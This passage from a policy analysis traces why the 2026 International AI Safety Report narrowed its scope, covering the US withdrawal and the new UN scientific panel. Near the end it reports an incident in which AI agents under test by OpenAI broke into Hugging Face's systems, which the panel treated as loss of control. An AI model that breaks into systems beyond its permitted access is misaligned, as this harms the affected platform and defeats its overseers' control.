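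No American official appears to have explained why, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment. The reason could have been something in the text or a wider retreat from international bodies. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, weeks before the 2026 Report came out.

The wording is unlikely to have put the United States off the Report. The Report already used "general-purpose AI" and the three categories of risk in January 2025, when the United States had a nominee on the panel. If American officials disliked language about fairness or the environment, the 2026 Report should have suited them better, because its narrower scope leaves out bias and environmental harm. Mowshowitz thought that talk of diversity and inclusion put the Americans off the Paris statement, but that is a blogger's explanation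 and concerns a different document.

A change of government explains more. Bengio's team finished the 2025 Report in December 2024, under President Biden, and published it nine days after President Trump took office. Vance's speech followed within two weeks. One organiser told Axios (2025) that, by September 2025, American officials did not always attend international safety meetings that other Americans went to. Common Dreams reported on American opposition to global AI rules at the time of the Delhi summit in February 2026, where Bengio's team presented the new edition. The Trump administration had publicly scorned "hand-wringing about safety" and might not have wanted its name on any international AI safety report, whatever the wording, though this does not rule out an objection to the contents.

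By November 2025, Bengio's team had added a reassurance for governments to the page that describes the panel, stating that its members had given "technical feedback only" and did not endorse any policy or regulatory approach. The corresponding page of the 2025 Report has no such sentence. The team didn't explain the addition. It may have hoped to make participation easier for governments that opposed regulation, but the sentence did not persuade Washington to participate.

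Americans outside the government stayed involved. Arvind Narayanan, Alondra Nelson and Stuart Russell were senior advisers to the 2026 Report. OpenAI, which was not among the industry reviewers in 2025, joined Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft in reviewing it.

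## Why did bias, privacy, copyright and the environment leave the report in 2026?

The 2026 Report covers fewer risks than the 2025 Report, although both are about general-purpose AI and use the same three categories of risk. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 Report to "emerging risks", which they defined as "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". They explain in a footnote that this scope is narrower than in 2025, when the report also covered "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright".

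| Category | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
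| Malfunctions | Bias | No heading |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Systemic risks | Global AI R&D divide | No heading |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | No heading |
| Systemic risks | Environmental risks | No heading |
| Systemic risks | Privacy risks | No heading |
| Systemic risks | Copyright infringement | No heading |
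| Systemic risks | No heading | Risks to human autonomy |

The 2026 report drops six headings and adds one, which reduces the number of risks from 13 to eight. All four malicious use risks remain. Bias, previously listed next to loss of control, is no longer among the malfunctions. Systemic risks fall from six to two, including the new heading, human autonomy. It covers signs that relying on AI weakens critical thinking, as well as "AI companion" apps, which have tens of millions of users.

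The footnote names only four of the six missing subjects. The other two, market concentration and the global divide in research, are not in the executive summary's list of risks either, though traces of both remain. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that the edition reviews "concentration of power", and the report mentions that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which helps to explain why so few companies do it. The divide reappears as a gap in who uses AI, with over half the population using it in some countries but probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Bias also left a trace, since the report notes that AI performs worse in languages that are rare in its training data, though it presents this as a limit on what AI can do.

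### What counts as "emerging"?

Bengio and colleagues wrote that some "emerging" risks were already causing documented harm. They kept scams, faked sexual images and unreliable answers but dropped biased outputs and privacy violations, although the 2025 Report had called all of these harms well established. Their choice therefore did not depend only on whether a harm was already occurring.

The definition doesn't quite explain which risks stayed in the report. People can make fake sexual images with old image generators, and a companion app can make someone lonelier without using the most capable model. Neither risk clearly arises at the frontier of capabilities, yet the report kept both. Environmental harm fits the definition better than either, given how much energy the most advanced models use.

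The introduction to the 2026 Report adds uncertainty as a second criterion. The Report concentrates on the most uncertain issues because the evidence dilemma is most acute "where scientific understanding is thinnest". This criterion fits loss of control and biological weapons. But the Report also acknowledges that some of the risks it kept, such as harms from AI-generated media, now have "robust empirical evidence", while the environmental effects of AI remain hard to measure.

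The list of eight risks fits the EU's Code of Practice fairly well. It keeps all four of the risks that companies following the Code must always consider. Bengio was helping to write the Code's safety chapter in the first half of 2025, while his team was planning the new edition. He may have carried some of the Code's priorities into the report, although the list also includes jobs and human autonomy, which are not among the Code's four risks.

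The 2026 report also brought back the word "frontier", this time to describe the risks rather than the AI. To explain its focus, the report quoted the Bletchley Declaration's sentence about safety risks at the frontier. It noted that the Declaration also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, but left those to other assessments, which it said it aimed to complement.

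### The reasons Bengio gave

In the foreword, Bengio presented the narrower scope as one of several changes to make the Report "even more useful and accessible". He said the change followed "extensive consultation", but did not say whom the team had consulted or what advice it had received. He thought rigorous analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high. He also wanted the Report to complement other efforts, and named one, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

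Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) had proposed this kind of division of labour in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, five months before the 2025 Report came out. They argued that no single body could be fast, rigorous, comprehensive and acceptable to every government. A broad report would win over more countries but would take longer and give them more to disagree about. A narrow one could keep up with the technology, but countries more worried about missing out on AI might see its scope as "an implicit prioritization of advanced AI risks". They therefore recommended that the UN produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved, and that independent scientists write a narrow one on advanced AI at least once a year.

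Two signatories of that paper, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, are in the 2026 writing group, and a third, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was an informal reviewer. According to the paper, signing it does not imply agreement with every point. But the paper still makes it less likely that Bengio's team invented the division of labour afterwards to excuse a cut made for other reasons.

### The UN panel

An advisory body that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2023 recommended a scientific panel on AI. In September 2024, the member states endorsed the idea in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiation over the details, which The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls "arduous". The General Assembly established the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025.

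The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's job is to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, according to its *FAQ*. It publishes an annual report, and shorter "thematic briefs" when it sees a need, but does not prescribe policy. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats. Members serve in a personal capacity, no more than two may share a nationality, and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

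The UN panel differs from the one Pouget and colleagues wanted. They wanted governments to help write its report, as governments do with the IPCC's summaries, because the resulting support would make up for the slowness. They warned that a purely scientific UN panel might dilute the discussion of risk without gaining that support. There are now two reports by independent experts, and they differ mainly in subject.

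The two bodies also share a leader. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the UN panel's members elected Bengio as co-chair with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Two senior advisers to the 2026 Report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the panel.

The official explanation fits the dates poorly. Bengio's team planned the 2026 Report between February and July 2025, before the General Assembly had created the panel. The Assembly appointed the panel's members only in February 2026, the month the Report came out, so the panel had not yet produced any of the work the Report was meant to complement. Because governments had promised the panel in 2024, Bengio could reasonably expect some work from it, but he could not know how well it would cover what his team was leaving out.

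### Did the UN panel pick up the missing subjects?

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a Preliminary Report that briefly discusses most of the topics dropped from the International AI Safety Report. It has fewer than 40 pages before the references and covers the benefits of AI as well as the risks.

- **Bias.** The panel notes in a few sentences that biased AI can lead to illegal discrimination. The 2025 Report had spent eight pages on the subject. The panel has more on neglected languages, including a case in which software translating into Tigrinya turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".
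- **Privacy.** The main worry is surveillance of whole populations by governments and businesses. The panel also mentions the intimate data that companion apps collect.
- **Environment.** A short passage covers energy, water, emissions, minerals and electronic waste, and the panel lists the lack of standard measurements among the gaps in the evidence.
- **Market concentration.** This gets much more attention. At several steps in the supply chain for advanced AI, a single company has at least 80% of the world market.
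- **The global divide.** The panel argues that access to AI is not enough if a country has no influence over how others develop it. It cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.
- **Copyright.** It comes up only in passing, once as a legal uncertainty that may put off investors and once in a list of questions for further study.

Copyright has therefore nearly fallen out of both reports. The other subjects lost detail in the move, and the approach to them changed. The panel treats bias and privacy largely as matters of human rights, and recommends that organisations assess AI's effects on those rights throughout its life, as Ciarán Seoighe had wanted in 2024. The panel also writes about the legal accountability of developers, which the heading "malfunctions" had tended to obscure. People in the present-harm camp might well prefer this treatment,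 even though it is short.

If there was a bargain, the panel didn't keep its half. The Preliminary Report discusses loss of control several times, and one passage lists bias, deception, flattery and loss of control together as failures to make AI act in line with human goals. Bengio's own team had just separated bias from loss of control in its own report.

In July the panel put the environment first in its list of planned briefs, but its first brief was about loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a September press release, describes the panel's study of an incident that summer. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had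 come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". His other report was supposed to specialise in this kind of risk. A later brief returned to broader concerns. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a November summary, reports the panel's finding that countries can benefit from AI without building their own frontier models.

A scientific panel would understandably respond to such an incident, but the overlap suggests that the two bodies never strictly divided the field. In its *FAQ*, the UN panel explains at some length how it differs from other initiatives but doesn't mention any arrangement with Bengio's team.

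### Other explanations

The secretariat's host had changed its priorities. In February 2025, the month planning for the new edition began, the British government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias then disappeared from the Report. The heading of the section on fake content also gained the words "criminal activity", and crime was one of the institute's new priorities.

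There is no direct evidence that the institute influenced the scope, though the coincidence is suggestive. By Stephen Clare's account, the secretariat had no say over content. An institute devoted to security would also have had little reason to ask for a new section on loneliness and critical thinking.

The writers had changed too. Clare and Carina Prunkl replaced Daniel Privitera as lead writers, and Chinasa Okolo and Deborah Raji were no longer in the writing group. Tobin South, who had led the work on privacy in 2025, became an informal reviewer. But the departures may be a result of the new scope rather than the reason for it, since a team that isn't covering privacy doesn't need a privacy specialist. Privitera also advised Bengio throughout the planning phase. Prunkl had criticised the split between near-term and long-term problems in 2020, so she was unlikely to want another like it.

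Length is probably part of the reason. The 2025 Report had nearly 300 pages, and Bengio and colleagues cut the next one to about 220. Its eight risks take up 51 pages, a little over six each, so keeping the other six subjects at that length would have added almost 40. But the team gave seven pages to human autonomy, nearly as many as bias had received the year before, so a shortage of space doesn't explain why they dropped bias in particular.

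### Reactions

Some readers simply noted the change. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins used "A narrower focus on emerging risks" as a heading in its summary of the Report. Vaishnaw's foreword leans slightly towards a broader focus. The minister mentioned concentration of power and called for "fair access to compute and data", which is more relevant to the divide that had lost its heading than to most of the remaining risks.

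The people most likely to object to dropping these subjects stayed on. Alondra Nelson, Arvind Narayanan, Vidushi Marda and Marietje Schaake are senior advisers to the 2026 Report, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation reviewed it. They may have been satisfied that the UN would take over those subjects, or have thought it better to keep some influence over the rest of the report.

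### The end of a truce, or a shorter list?

The broad coverage of 2024 and 2025 may have been a compromise between the present-harm and catastrophic-risk camps. On this view, Bengio's team included bias and privacy to keep the present-harm camp on board, and dropped them once another body could cover them. The cuts support this view, since all six missing subjects were ones the present-harm camp cared about, while the catastrophic-risk camp lost none of its subjects.

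The timing fits the truce theory less well. Governments promised a UN panel in September 2024, about three months before the team finished the 2025 Report, yet that Report still covered all 13 risks. The present-harm camp also kept more of its topics in the 2026 Report than the theory predicts, including scams, faked sexual images and jobs, and it gained a section on harm to people who use chatbots today.

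The other reading, that the categories held and the team only shortened the list, is partly right, because the names survived and a new risk fitted easily under "systemic risks". But the categories now group less varied risks. In 2025, "malfunctions" included both discrimination and loss of control. Without bias, it covers only unreliable AI and uncontrollable AI, which few people would have thought to separate. The UN panel didn't use the three categories and sorted its findings into seven domains, such as economics and human rights.

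Records of the consultation would help decide between these readings. If advisers from the present-harm camp agreed to the cuts because the UN would cover those subjects, the cuts would look like the end of a truce. If governments mostly complained that the 2025 Report was too long, the cuts would look like editing for length. The date of the decision also matters, because an outline from spring 2025 that left out bias would mean the team had cut the subject before the panel legally existed. The institute's change of priorities would then look more important.

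If researchers find a form of bias that appears only in the most capable models, it will meet the definition of an emerging risk, and the writers will have to decide whether to return bias to "malfunctions" in a later edition.
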